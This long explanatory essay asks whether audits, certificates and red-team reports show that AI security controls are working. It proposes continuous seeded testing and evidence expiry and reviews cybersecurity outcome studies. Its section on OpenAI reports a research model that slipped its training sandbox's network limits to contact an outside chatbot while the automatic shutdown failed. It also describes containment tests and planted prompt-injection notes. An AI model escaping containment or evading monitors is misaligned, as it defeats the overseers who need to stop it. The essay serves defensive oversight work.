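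The auditor examined a management system, and Help Net Security lists the areas covered as governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management. The DLP rule belongs to Microsoft Purview, which Microsoft's overview lists among the services that support Copilot, separately from the two services in the certificate's scope. But the faulty code may have been in Copilot itself, so the rule's place in Purview doesn't establish that the fault was outside that scope.

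A software fault is also not necessarily a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet one of the standard's requirements. A company that receives complaints, traces the cause and deploys a fix can meet those requirements even though its software was broken. An auditor might reasonably have asked why 13 days passed between the first reports and the alert, or why nobody had tested the Sent Items folder before release. Neither Help Net Security nor Windows Report says whether an auditor asked either question.

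The auditor in March 2026 would also have worked from samples. BSI's *Assessment Report* on an earlier surveillance audit of Microsoft 365, against other ISO standards, records that the auditors sampled evidence. If she sampled Copilot's incidents or software releases, the sample may not have included this fault. If she had tried the rule herself, it would probably have worked, because Microsoft had deployed the fix by then.

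Copilot changed a good deal between the two certificates. Help Net Security reports that Copilot now uses GPT-5 by default and offers Anthropic's Claude models as an option, and that the certificate now also covers Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. One advantage of a management system is that it can cover all of this without a new certificate for each model, but this also means that a customer can't use the certificate to tell which configuration is running.

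The DLP rule has changed as well. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announced that, from mid-April, such rules would cover labelled Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all storage locations, including users' own devices. This was an improvement, and customers did not have to alter their rules, but a customer who had tested files on a laptop in March would have had an outdated result by the summer. Harry Mylonas, a specialist in cloud governance, told The Stack that a customer's security is "only as strong as the provider's latest code push".

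The certificate and the failure are therefore compatible, and nothing in the public record suggests that the auditor was careless or that Microsoft misled her. A customer could not have learned from the 2025 certificate whether Copilot was leaving confidential emails alone in January, or from the 2026 certificate whether it was doing so in May.

### The objection that nothing is certain

An auditor could fairly complain that this requirement is impossible to meet, because no document can guarantee that a control works at the moment someone reads it. Testers report how many attacks they tried, auditors state their scope and period, and certificates name a standard. If the people who write these documents describe the limits honestly, it seems unreasonable to blame them for not removing those limits.

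The auditor is right about the documents. The problem is what readers infer from them.

| Document | What it supports | What a hurried reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | In February, fewer than 1% of requests like the testers' would have got through on the copy they tested | Attackers can't get through |
| Compliance filing | In April, an executive declared that the bank had met certain obligations | The regulator has checked the controls |
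| Clean audit | The evidence for the year to 30 June met the agreed criteria in all material respects | The controls work |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certifier found that a supplier's management system meets the standard | The supplier's product is secure |

People may well make these inferences. Windows Report's headline calls the Copilot review an "AI Security Audit" with "Zero Issues", but the article describes an audit of how Microsoft manages AI. Mylonas believes that most senior executives think they have met their duty of care once they have applied a label. Collab365 Spaces had access to the same announcement and interpreted it correctly. It advises administrators to treat the certificate as evidence about the supplier and to check their own permissions before they enable new AI agents.

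Authors share some of the responsibility, because they know how people will use their work. On the first page of their reports, red teamers could state which version they attacked, and auditors could list the tools outside their scope. These notes would take little work, and a manager would be less likely to overlook them there than in an appendix. However, they couldn't cover a tool that didn't exist when they were written.

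Even without certainty, some evidence is stronger than other evidence. The February test justified confidence in a narrow claim, and a newer test of both tools would justify confidence in a broader one. The bank's managers can learn whether card orders bypass the permission check without a guarantee about every possible attack. An engineer could find out in a few minutes by trying to order a card on someone else's test account.

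## How can an organisation find out whether a control works today?

Suppose the engineer tries that card order and it goes through. Her colleagues fix the fault within a day by routing card orders through the permission check. But it had been there for three months, and the bank found it only because somebody thought to look. To catch the next fault sooner, the bank needs a routine with six steps: state the claim, record the configuration, collect operating data, run harmless tests that the control should catch, set the dates and events after which the evidence is no longer valid, and decide in advance what to do when evidence is missing.

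### The claim and the configuration

The bank can start from the claim in the engineer's assurance case that no more than one forbidden request in 1,000 takes effect in the configuration now running. The engineer then records what that configuration contains: the prompts, tools, permission rules, login system version, filter and monitor settings, and the name and version of the supplier's model. Most of these are files, so a program can reduce them to a hash, a short string that changes if any of the files changes. Every hour, the program recomputes the hash and compares it with the one stored beside the last test result. If the two differ, the test result may no longer apply, and the engineer can look up what changed.

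The program should read the list of tools from the running system. If it relied on a list typed in April, the hash would have stayed the same when the card tool was added in August. The program can't read anything the supplier keeps private, such as the hosted model's weights. For those parts, the bank depends on a model name with a fixed version, a contract that requires notice of changes, and repeated tests of how the model behaves.

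### What the logs can show

Operating data include the number of requests that reach each tool, the check's approvals and refusals, its errors and its response times. These data can reveal that a control has stopped. If the check made 1,900 decisions yesterday and none today, somebody should find out why. The data can't show that the control is effective, because a check that wrongly approved every request would log just as many decisions, with no errors.

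The bank can learn more if every night it matches each completed change of contact details and each card order to an approval, a comparison that a careful auditor makes once a year. This would have exposed the August fault even if nobody had attacked, because a customer's legitimate order for her own card would also have had no approval. The comparison can't detect a forbidden request that the check wrongly approved, so the bank also has to make some forbidden requests itself.

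### Planting harmless failures

A seeded test is a harmless event that an organisation plants to see whether a control catches it. The bank opens several accounts that belong to no customer and uses them like this:

| Control | What the bank plants | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | A script logs in as one test customer and asks every tool to act on another test customer's account | The check refuses and logs each refusal |
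| Input filter | A note on a test account tells the assistant to end its reply with a nonsense word | The filter blocks the note |
| Monitor | A script changes the phone numbers of many test accounts within minutes | The fraud team receives an alert, and someone acts on it within the agreed time |

The script should send most of its forbidden requests straight to the check, because the model might decline to pass them on. It should also send some permitted requests, which should succeed. Otherwise a server that was down would pass the test, because every forbidden request would fail.

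The tests should run on the live system, since February's testers used a copy that may have had different settings. The script restores the phone numbers afterwards, and any cards go to the bank's own address. The filter's results vary, so the bank should plant many notes and track the share that the filter blocks. A fall from 97 in 100 to 80 matters even though the filter still blocks most of the notes.

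Human reviewers need testing too. Srivastava's R-BED gives credit for human oversight only when someone has measured it with planted errors at a realistic workload. The measurements include how often reviewers miss an error, how often they intervene wrongly and how quickly they escalate. If a reviewer can't block or reverse the action, the claim that oversight works is refuted. At the bank, an analyst who spots a takeover but can't switch off the tool doesn't count as a safeguard.

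### How long a broken control goes unnoticed

Suppose a test runs every *T* hours, and the check breaks at a random moment between two tests. The next test is on average *T*/2 hours away. If each test catches a broken check with probability *d*, the bank needs 1/*d* tests on average, which means waiting for 1/*d* − 1 further intervals after the first one. The mean delay before the bank finds the failure is therefore

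*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

For daily tests with *d* = 0.8, this gives 24 × (1.25 − 0.5) = 18 hours, and for a yearly test that never misses, half a year. An attacker who sends 100,000 requests a month could make about 2,500 attempts in 18 hours and 600,000 in six months. A frequent test can therefore protect customers better than a much more thorough yearly one.

The value of *d* depends on how badly the check is failing. One forbidden request is enough to expose a check that has stopped completely. If the check fails on 5% of requests, 32 varied requests a day have an 81% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95³²). If it fails on one request in 1,000, the same 32 requests have only a 3% chance, and the mean delay grows to about a month. The bank therefore needs both a small daily test to find out whether the check has broken and an occasional test with 3,000 requests to support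 the claim about one in 1,000.

The formula holds only if each test has an independent chance of catching the failure. But "80%" could mean that the script always catches four kinds of failure out of five and never catches the fifth. The bank would then find the first four after 12 hours on average and would never find the fifth, even if it ran the script every minute.

The formula also assumes that a failure lasts until somebody finds it, but a two-day outage like the one in May might end first. Daily testing would run two tests during the outage, with a 96% chance of catching it (1 − 0.2²). A single test on a random day of the year would have about a 0.5% chance of falling within those two days.

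Customers remain exposed until someone acts, so the bank should add its response time to the delay. It can avoid the delay for faults introduced with new software by running the tests before each release and blocking the release if any fail.

### When evidence expires

Evidence expiry is the date or event after which a test result no longer supports a claim about the running system. The bank should set a date as well as a list of events, because it won't notice every event. At the invented rate of change used earlier, a result has a 90% chance of still being valid after 16 days, so the bank might treat the result of its large test as expired after two weeks.

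Srivastava proposes that when a component changes, only the evidence that depends on that component should be invalidated. Each test result has a record that lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is. A table then gives the effect of the change. He offers the table's entries as illustrative defaults, and an organisation should set and justify its own.

| How far the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
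|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the organisation can't use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test. The system may keep running on the old permission until a stated deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim that relied on it returns to "unresolved".

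If the bank's supplier releases a new model, the engineer's test of the permission check needs only a short review. The test hardly depends on the model, because her script sent its requests straight to the check. Her assumption that the model makes a forbidden request in at most one conversation in 1,000 depends critically on the model, so it becomes invalid and she has to redo that half of her argument. The arrival of the card tool was a major change to something on which February's test depended critically, so it would have invalidated that test in August.

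This saves a lot of work, but only if the dependencies are listed correctly. Srivastava partly guards against omissions by requiring a retest after any change larger than a patch when a record lists no dependencies. This doesn't help if the record lists some dependencies but omits others. Many small patches can also add up to a major change, and Srivastava leaves organisations to set their own limit on them.

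Brundage and colleagues want something similar for audits of AI companies, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The timing of reviews would follow the speed of change:

- periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture
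- a review after each major event, such as a new release or a serious incident
- continuous automated monitoring of things that change fast, such as a configuration

Certifiers could adopt the same principle and let a product's certificate lapse after a material change. The EU AI Act will require something similar, a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If every revised prompt counted, a bank that made four relevant changes a month would seldom hold a valid certificate. But a certificate holder that made the decision itself would have a reason to call each change minor. A certifier that automatically received a hash of the configuration would at least know that something had changed and could ask what.

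### When evidence is missing

On some mornings the bank will have no test result, perhaps because the script crashed or somebody changed the configuration an hour ago. If the managers' dashboard still shows yesterday's green light, they will assume the control passed. The bank should decide beforehand what to do when a result is missing, because a manager who has to choose on the day will be under pressure to keep the assistant running.

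The bank could switch off both tools and send customers to the telephone line, while the assistant continues to answer questions. But if the script fails to run on 2% of days, this would needlessly interrupt service about seven times a year. Giving staff two hours to rerun the test would avoid most of these interruptions. A manager may also allow an exception, but it should include her name and an end date, or it will become permanent.

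With these rules in place, a manager who asks on the morning of 5 December whether the permission check works could receive this record:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | No more than one forbidden request in 1,000 takes effect |
| Configuration | Same hash as at the last full test |
| Full test | 30 November: 3,000 varied forbidden requests to each tool, none took effect |
| Daily test | 7 a.m. today: 32 forbidden requests to each tool, all refused; permitted requests succeeded |
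| Operating data | Every change and card order up to midnight matches an approval |
| Expiry | 14 December, or at once if the tools, the permission rules or the login system change |
| If evidence is missing | Two hours to rerun the test, then the duty manager switches off both tools |

The record gives her recent evidence about both tools in the configuration customers are using, which none of her three earlier documents could provide. It doesn't guarantee that nobody will get past the check at noon.

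### Software that keeps the record

One engineer can maintain this record for one check, but a company with hundreds of controls needs software. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that organisations should generate evidence of trustworthiness continuously instead of relying on a static certificate. They borrow the word "posture" from cybersecurity, where it means the current state of an organisation's defences. They compared thirteen frameworks for auditing AI and found that they were built around documents and lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that AI agents require. Their own framework did well on the benchmark used for this comparison, but they also designed that benchmark.

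In September 2026, Lupo and colleagues described software that puts the idea into practice. It arranges claims in a tree. The root is the claim that somebody is accountable for, such as the bank's claim about forbidden requests. The branches are objectives and risks, and the leaves are tests of controls. The software accepts evidence at a leaf only if the evidence's scope, configuration, origin, age and integrity match what is running now. Each leaf's score is the average of its accepted observations, and each branch's score is a weighted average of the scores below it.

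An average can hide a serious failure, so the software also gives each claim one of four results:

- **Pass:** the evidence meets the thresholds.
- **Pass with exceptions:** the claim passes overall, but a part that the policy does not make mandatory has a problem.
- **Fail:** a mandatory part fails, or a score misses its threshold.
- **Inconclusive:** required evidence is missing or does not match the current configuration.

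Suppose the bank gives contact details a weight of 0.8 and card orders 0.2, and sets a threshold of 0.75. If every test of contact details passes and every test of card orders fails, the weighted average is 0.8, above the threshold. The result is still "fail" because the bank has made both branches mandatory. In August, before anyone had tested card orders, the result would have been "inconclusive". The bank's managers had no "inconclusive" category and treated the absence of bad news as a pass.

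The organisation, not the software, decides what happens after an inconclusive result. Its policy may block the action or allow it as a recorded exception.

Lupo and colleagues tried the software on RepoAudit, an AI tool that searches programs for bugs. They ran RepoAudit 40 times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, and kept the evidence from all 80 runs. Then they changed the policy and timed how long the software took to publish a new result. The slowest of three updates took 1.1 milliseconds. They also simulated 1,000 settings in which a company might use the tool. The slowest of 30 complete updates took 1.62 seconds, within the five-second limit they had set beforehand. When they switched models, the software correctly withdrew the old evidence and reported "inconclusive".

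The experiment measured how fast the software recalculated, not whether the control worked. Timing started after RepoAudit had finished, so the software would have been just as fast if RepoAudit had missed every bug. The 1,000 settings were also copies of a single set of evidence. Speed matters to a company whose AI agents submit code all day, because a slow check would hold up every change. The bank tests only once a day, so the rule about matching configurations is more useful to it than speed. Neither helps if the evidence is wrong, because the software can't correct a mislabelled test.

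### Continuous monitoring in the US government

NIST addressed this problem for US federal agencies in 2011 with its guide *Information Security Continuous Monitoring* (SP 800-137). In the guide, "continuous" means often enough to support decisions about risk, so an agency sets a frequency for each control and checks the more changeable ones more often. Lupo and colleagues cite the guide as a precedent, but find that this kind of monitoring has no explicit "inconclusive" result for AI controls whose behaviour varies.

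FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, shows how hard it is to move from documents to monitoring. Under its older process, a supplier writes a security plan that often exceeds 800 pages, and assessors return once a year. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced a faster route called 20x, which relies on automated checks of "Key Security Indicators".

The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* require suppliers to complete automated checks at least every seven days or every three days, depending on the level of certification. Checks of things a machine can't examine must take place at least every three months. If each check has an 80% chance of catching a failure, weekly checks catch it after an average of about five days, checks every three days after a little over two days, and quarterly checks after more than two months.

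Three other provisions would suit the bank:

- If the checking process itself fails, the supplier must treat that as a vulnerability.
- Assessors may not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produces it.
- Assessors must find out whether the checks cover all the listed parts of the service.

The last of these could have led an assessor to the card tool, provided that the list was up to date.

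FedRAMP's checks mainly establish that suppliers are carrying out their own security decisions as expected. Assessors must also verify that a supplier's processes consistently produce the security outcome it has documented. This goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit normally does, but the supplier writes the outcome itself, and an undemanding one is easier to achieve. FedRAMP, rather than the assessor, gives the overall verdict, so a supplier can't get a lenient one by choosing a lenient assessor.

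FedRAMP issued its Consolidated Rules for 2026 that summer, and suppliers have only begun to qualify under them. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a full Class C certification, the class closest to the old "moderate" level. Seven products had the entry-level Class A, and nearly 100 had started the process. Others, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, hold certifications from the pilot phase. FedRAMP expects to stop accepting new applications under the old process around July 2027 and to offer Class D, for the most demanding uses, by August 2027.

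Agencies should check a service's class before they rely on the new method. Class A is designed for suppliers that already have a commercial security certification, and its estimated cost of under $10,000 assumes that the supplier already has a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Class A adds only a small part of the monitoring, so an agency that buys a Class A service still relies heavily on an accountant's opinion about a past period.

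### OpenAI's containment tests

OpenAI needs to find out whether its controls work more quickly than a cloud supplier does, because its models may try to get around them. On 18 November 2026 it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards from training to release. It had tightened them after the July breach described earlier, which led it to pause some frontier training in August, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

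A smaller lapse on 20 September shows more about monitoring. An OpenAI research model found a gap in the network restrictions around its training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

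In this case the monitor worked but the response failed. A seeded test that ended when the alert arrived would have recorded a success, so the bank should continue its own monitor test until somebody has switched off the tools.

OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. It also keeps testing the containment by having several of its strongest models work together to reach the internet or break through the boundaries, according to a Japanese summary of its safety measures, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A monitor alerts security staff and automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet. These tests resemble real attacks more closely than a fixed script, but a more capable model in training might find a route that the current models missed.

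OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a stop function. As a precaution, the models' output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, since OpenAI could then no longer intervene.

The 35 seconds start with the decision, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. With September's figures, if the person had decided at once, the total would have been less than 19 minutes, compared with nearly three hours: 15 minutes for the alert, three for the acknowledgement and about half a minute for the halt. To shorten the total much further, OpenAI would have to detect problems faster, because the halt is already the shortest part.

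Safety cases are less advanced. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework. The November document adds a safety review of the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. That is the right kind of rule, but its strength depends on how much evidence OpenAI requires and who judges it.

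### What the routine can miss

A test loses value once people know it well. Developers who see the bank's filter fail on the same ten planted notes will adjust it until it blocks those ten, and they may believe they have improved it. The bank should have someone outside the development team write new notes regularly and keep them secret until the test. If the filter blocks 98 of 100 familiar notes but only 70 of 100 new ones, the lower figure is a better guide to how it would perform against an attacker. The planted notes should also look like ordinary ones, in case a language model can detect the test.

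A monitor can fail at the same time as the control it watches. If the permission check fails 10% of the time and the monitor 20%, unrelated failures would coincide 2% of the time. If both rely on the same login system, they could fail together up to 10% of the time. Srivastava uses the higher figure unless evidence shows that the controls fail independently. The bank could investigate this by degrading both at once in a test environment. Srivastava would also test controls under heavy load, during partial outages and with the monitor not working.

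The hardest failures to catch are those that nobody has foreseen. A script that reads the list of tools from the running assistant will automatically cover any tool added later, but it will miss a program elsewhere in the bank that lets the assistant's messages reach customers' accounts by another route, because nobody has thought to look for one. The bank still needs testers who work without a script, especially after a large change. When they find a new way past the check, the engineer can add it to the daily test, so the bank will notice within about a day if the same fault returns.

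## Do compliant, audited or certified organisations have fewer security failures?

If organisations with certificates and clean audits have fewer security failures, the bank's board might prefer to rely on those rather than on daily tests, which take work. The outcome studies below measured conventional cybersecurity, not AI security controls, so they are only indirect evidence for the bank. They are more relevant to its permission check, which is conventional code, than to a filter built on a language model.

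### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched the Cyber Essentials scheme in 2014 to protect organisations from common, unsophisticated attacks over the internet. It requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

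The Cyber Essentials controls mitigated most of the vulnerabilities examined in two technical studies. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, cites a 2015 analysis in which the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities open to attack from the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of the 137 vulnerabilities found and partly mitigated another 29%. These results are about the controls themselves, so they don't establish that certified organisations keep them working.

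Pye Tait Consulting's own survey covered 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to likely overconfidence. The groups were also hard to compare because certification bodies passed the survey to their own clients, only 6% of the uncertified organisations phoned took part, and nobody matched them in detail with the certificate holders. The evaluators did not use breach counts to measure the scheme's effect, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not disclose them.

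Insurance claims come closest to a measure of outcomes. The evaluation repeats a figure from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. NCSC runs the scheme with the government. It says a later figure, 92%, comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. A UK minister said in a speech that such data "prove" the scheme works.

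That claim is too strong, partly because the free insurance is for organisations with a turnover below £20 million, so the figures may not apply to larger ones. Uncertified policyholders presumably bought their cover and may have had more reason to expect an attack, while organisations that received it free may forget to claim. The gap is large enough to count as evidence for the scheme, but the government can't check it against incident reports. Narayan (2025), a technology minister, told Parliament that the government knows which organisations are certified but not whether they reported an incident in the past year.

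NCSC also describes a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and saw about 80% fewer incidents. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the certificates. Of the 315 certificate holders who answered a question about supply-chain incidents in the evaluation, only 8% had noticed a reduction since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers' risks, while 35% had not and 57% could not say.

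### Precautions and audits

An Israeli study offers stronger evidence that precautions work. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a compulsory government survey to study 993 firms, 46% of which had handled an attack in the previous year. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents, but many firms invest in security only after an attack, and attackers prefer more valuable targets.

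To get around this, the researchers compared firms that had fully implemented a 2017 government directive on cyber defence with firms that knew about it but had implemented it partly or not at all. The directive came out early enough for firms to act on it before the attacks that the survey asked about. The 384 full implementers had taken 15.8 of 20 listed precautions on average, and 42% of them had an incident. The other 609 firms had taken 14.7, and 49% had an incident. If the firms were otherwise alike, the method would amount to a division:

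(49% − 42%) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ 6 percentage points per precaution.

Gandal and colleagues also adjusted for differences such as size, industry and use of cloud services. In their model, a large firm that uses cloud services has an 81% probability of an incident if it takes 13 precautions and 58% if it takes 18, a drop of about five percentage points per precaution. For the riskiest firms, taking all six basic precautions, which include two-factor authentication and up-to-date software, lowers the probability from 80% to 42%.

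The method's weak point is that it attributes the whole seven-point gap to about one extra precaution. If firms that implement a directive of more than 140 pages also maintain their precautions better, the estimate is too high. "Incident" is also defined broadly and includes attempted attacks that a security team dealt with. Even so, the study is good evidence that ordinary precautions reduce incidents, though it did not test whether a certificate reduces them.

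Audits may also help. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, studied audits of public companies' accounts, in which auditors test controls over the information systems that matter for financial reporting. She found that data breaches became less likely when audits improved for reasons that plausibly had nothing to do with the company. This makes it harder to attribute the result to careful companies choosing better auditors.

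### Certified management systems

There seems to be no peer-reviewed study that compares breach rates at firms with and without certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen) reports that researchers have mainly studied why firms adopt the standard and what stops them. A few studies examined share prices. Two of them, covering 32 and 25 firms, found no benefit from certification, while a study of 111 announcements found a positive reaction. Share prices reflect what investors believe about a firm's security, but investors can't see whether its controls work.

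An analysis of Norwegian electricity grid operators, listed among the university NTNU's publications, covers technical security but not breaches. It predicts that certification has a significant positive effect for small operators and indicates a negative effect for large ones, but is inconclusive for medium-sized ones. Because the results differ by operator size, a board can't draw a general rule from them.

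In South Korea, 27 of the 263 companies (10%) certified under a national scheme for information security and personal data had suffered data breaches by December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*. Whether that rate is high or low is unknown without the rate for similar uncertified companies. None of the 27 had lost its certificate, which is more worrying because customers could not use the register to find out which companies had failed. Asia Business Daily later reported that the government had decided to reform the scheme.

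### What perfect compliance leaves open

An organisation can follow a standard exactly and still have security failures. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined three US standards line by line, with at least three researchers reading each one. They assumed an organisation did everything the text required and nothing more, then rated each remaining problem by probability and severity.

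| Standard | Controls | Extremely high risk | High | Moderate | Low | Total problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 2 | 13 | 32 | 34 | 81 |
| Payment cards (PCI DSS) | 851 | 0 | 8 | 22 | 16 | 46 |
| Electricity grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| All three | 1,239 | 3 | 25 | 60 | 60 | 148 |

Four outside experts checked 49 of the problems, mostly the more serious ones. They confirmed 36 from their own experience or systems, called 10 plausible and rejected 3.

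The tax standard has a problem similar to the bank's trouble with the card tool. It requires an inventory of devices, but nobody has to compare it with the devices that ought to be there, so an attacker's machine could be listed as legitimate. Under the electricity standard, operators don't have to test software patches before installing them on live systems, which the researchers rated an extremely high risk. In two places, the card standard gives companies an incentive to weaken security, because assessors make certain extra checks only if a company has a particular control.

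Stevens and colleagues counted weaknesses in documents, not breaches, and they did not compare compliant organisations with others, so their findings don't suggest that compliance is useless. Many organisations do more than a standard requires. For example, New York City's cyber command, where two of the experts worked, has a board that reviews every request to change its systems. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, so some organisations probably do only the minimum.

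Standards bodies can fix such gaps if they hear about them. The researchers learned that the next version of the card standard would adopt their advice to protect a company's whole network, not only the part that holds card data. The tax authority sent only automated replies to nine attempts to contact it over three months.

### Target and the 851 controls

In September 2013, auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with the payment-card standard. In November, Target suffered a massive data breach.

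A common defence of the card standard is that a company that suffers a breach was not compliant at the time, whatever its last assessor concluded. That may be true of Target, since a lot can change in two months. But investigators who look for a lapse after a breach will nearly always find one. If each of the 851 controls has a 99.5% chance of being in order on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are is

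0.995⁸⁵¹ ≈ 0.014.

On those invented figures, about 99% of companies would be out of compliance on any given day, including most of those that never have a breach. To defend the standard properly, someone would have to inspect similar companies without breaches just as thoroughly and find fewer lapses. The defence also implies that a customer who saw Target's September result could not have known whether Target was still compliant in November.

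### How a useless certificate can look effective

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, certification has no effect on the chance of a breach. 400 of the firms are well run and each have a 5% chance of a breach each year, while the other 600 each have a 15% chance. Well-run firms are more likely to seek certification, so 300 of the 400 obtain the certificate, compared with 100 of the 600.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
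|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 300 | 100 |
| Other firms | 100 | 500 |
| Expected breaches in a year | 15 + 15 = 30 | 5 + 75 = 80 |
| True breach rate | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Share of breaches that firms discover and report | 80% | 40% |
| Reported breaches | 24 | 32 |
| Reported breach rate | 6.0% | 5.3% |

Certified firms have 44% fewer breaches per firm, even though the certificate had no effect. If they also discover and report a larger share of their breaches, as in the lower half of the table, the certificate appears to do harm.

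Real data show signs of both problems. S&P Global found that companies that disclosed at least one breach scored higher on information security, on average, than those that reported none. Larger firms are also more likely to be certified. In April 2023, about 31% of the UK's large private businesses held Cyber Essentials certification, compared with only 0.2% of private businesses with fewer than ten staff. In the Israeli survey, more than 80% of large firms with a significant internet presence had handled an attack, compared with 20% of small firms without one. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms could therefore end up comparing large targets with small ones.

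Studies that pool several schemes are also harder to interpret, because the schemes test different things. If one scheme halves breaches and another has no effect, a study with equal numbers of similar firms from each will show a 25% reduction, which is wrong for both schemes.

Organisations that own or sell a scheme benefit from favourable numbers, so the breach rates they publish are claims by interested parties. PECB, a certification company, has advertised that none of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015 happened at a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. If 5% of the companies at risk held the certificate and it had no effect, a list of 20 breaches would still include no certified company 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The Cyber Essentials insurance figures are better evidence than this claim or HITRUST's breach-free rate, because they at least have a comparison group.

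### A study that would settle the question for AI

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by testing AI controls directly instead of counting breaches. An independent team would run the same test attacks on the AI systems of certified and uncertified organisations and record how often each control failed. Because the team plants the attacks itself, the results wouldn't depend on organisations discovering or disclosing breaches.

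To avoid selection bias, the researchers would recruit only organisations that want the certificate. A lottery would give half of them subsidised certification at once, and the rest would wait a year. Better-run organisations would then end up in either group only by chance. The testers should not know which group an organisation is in.

Such a study could also be much smaller than one that counts breaches. Suppose testers can get past the permission check in 20% of uncertified assistants, and certification halves that share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

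*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 ≈ 196

organisations in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and 7.84 follows from the chosen levels of certainty. If they counted breaches instead, and certification cut the yearly rate from 2% to 1%, they would need about 2,300 in each group.

The testers should include attacks that the certification scheme doesn't use, or they may learn only that organisations had prepared for the scheme's own tests. They should repeat the tests every three months and record each configuration, to find out how long any benefit lasts. The researchers should report results separately for each scheme and each kind of control, since a scheme might improve permission checks but not filters. They should also report how many organisations withdraw from each group, because those with embarrassing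 results have the most reason to leave.

The main obstacle to the study is getting organisations and certifiers to take part. Organisations would have to let outsiders attack their live systems, and certifiers would have to risk a finding that their certificates make no difference. A government considering compulsory certification could pay for the study and make participation a condition of the subsidy. That would cost far less than making a whole industry buy certificates that might not reduce security failures.
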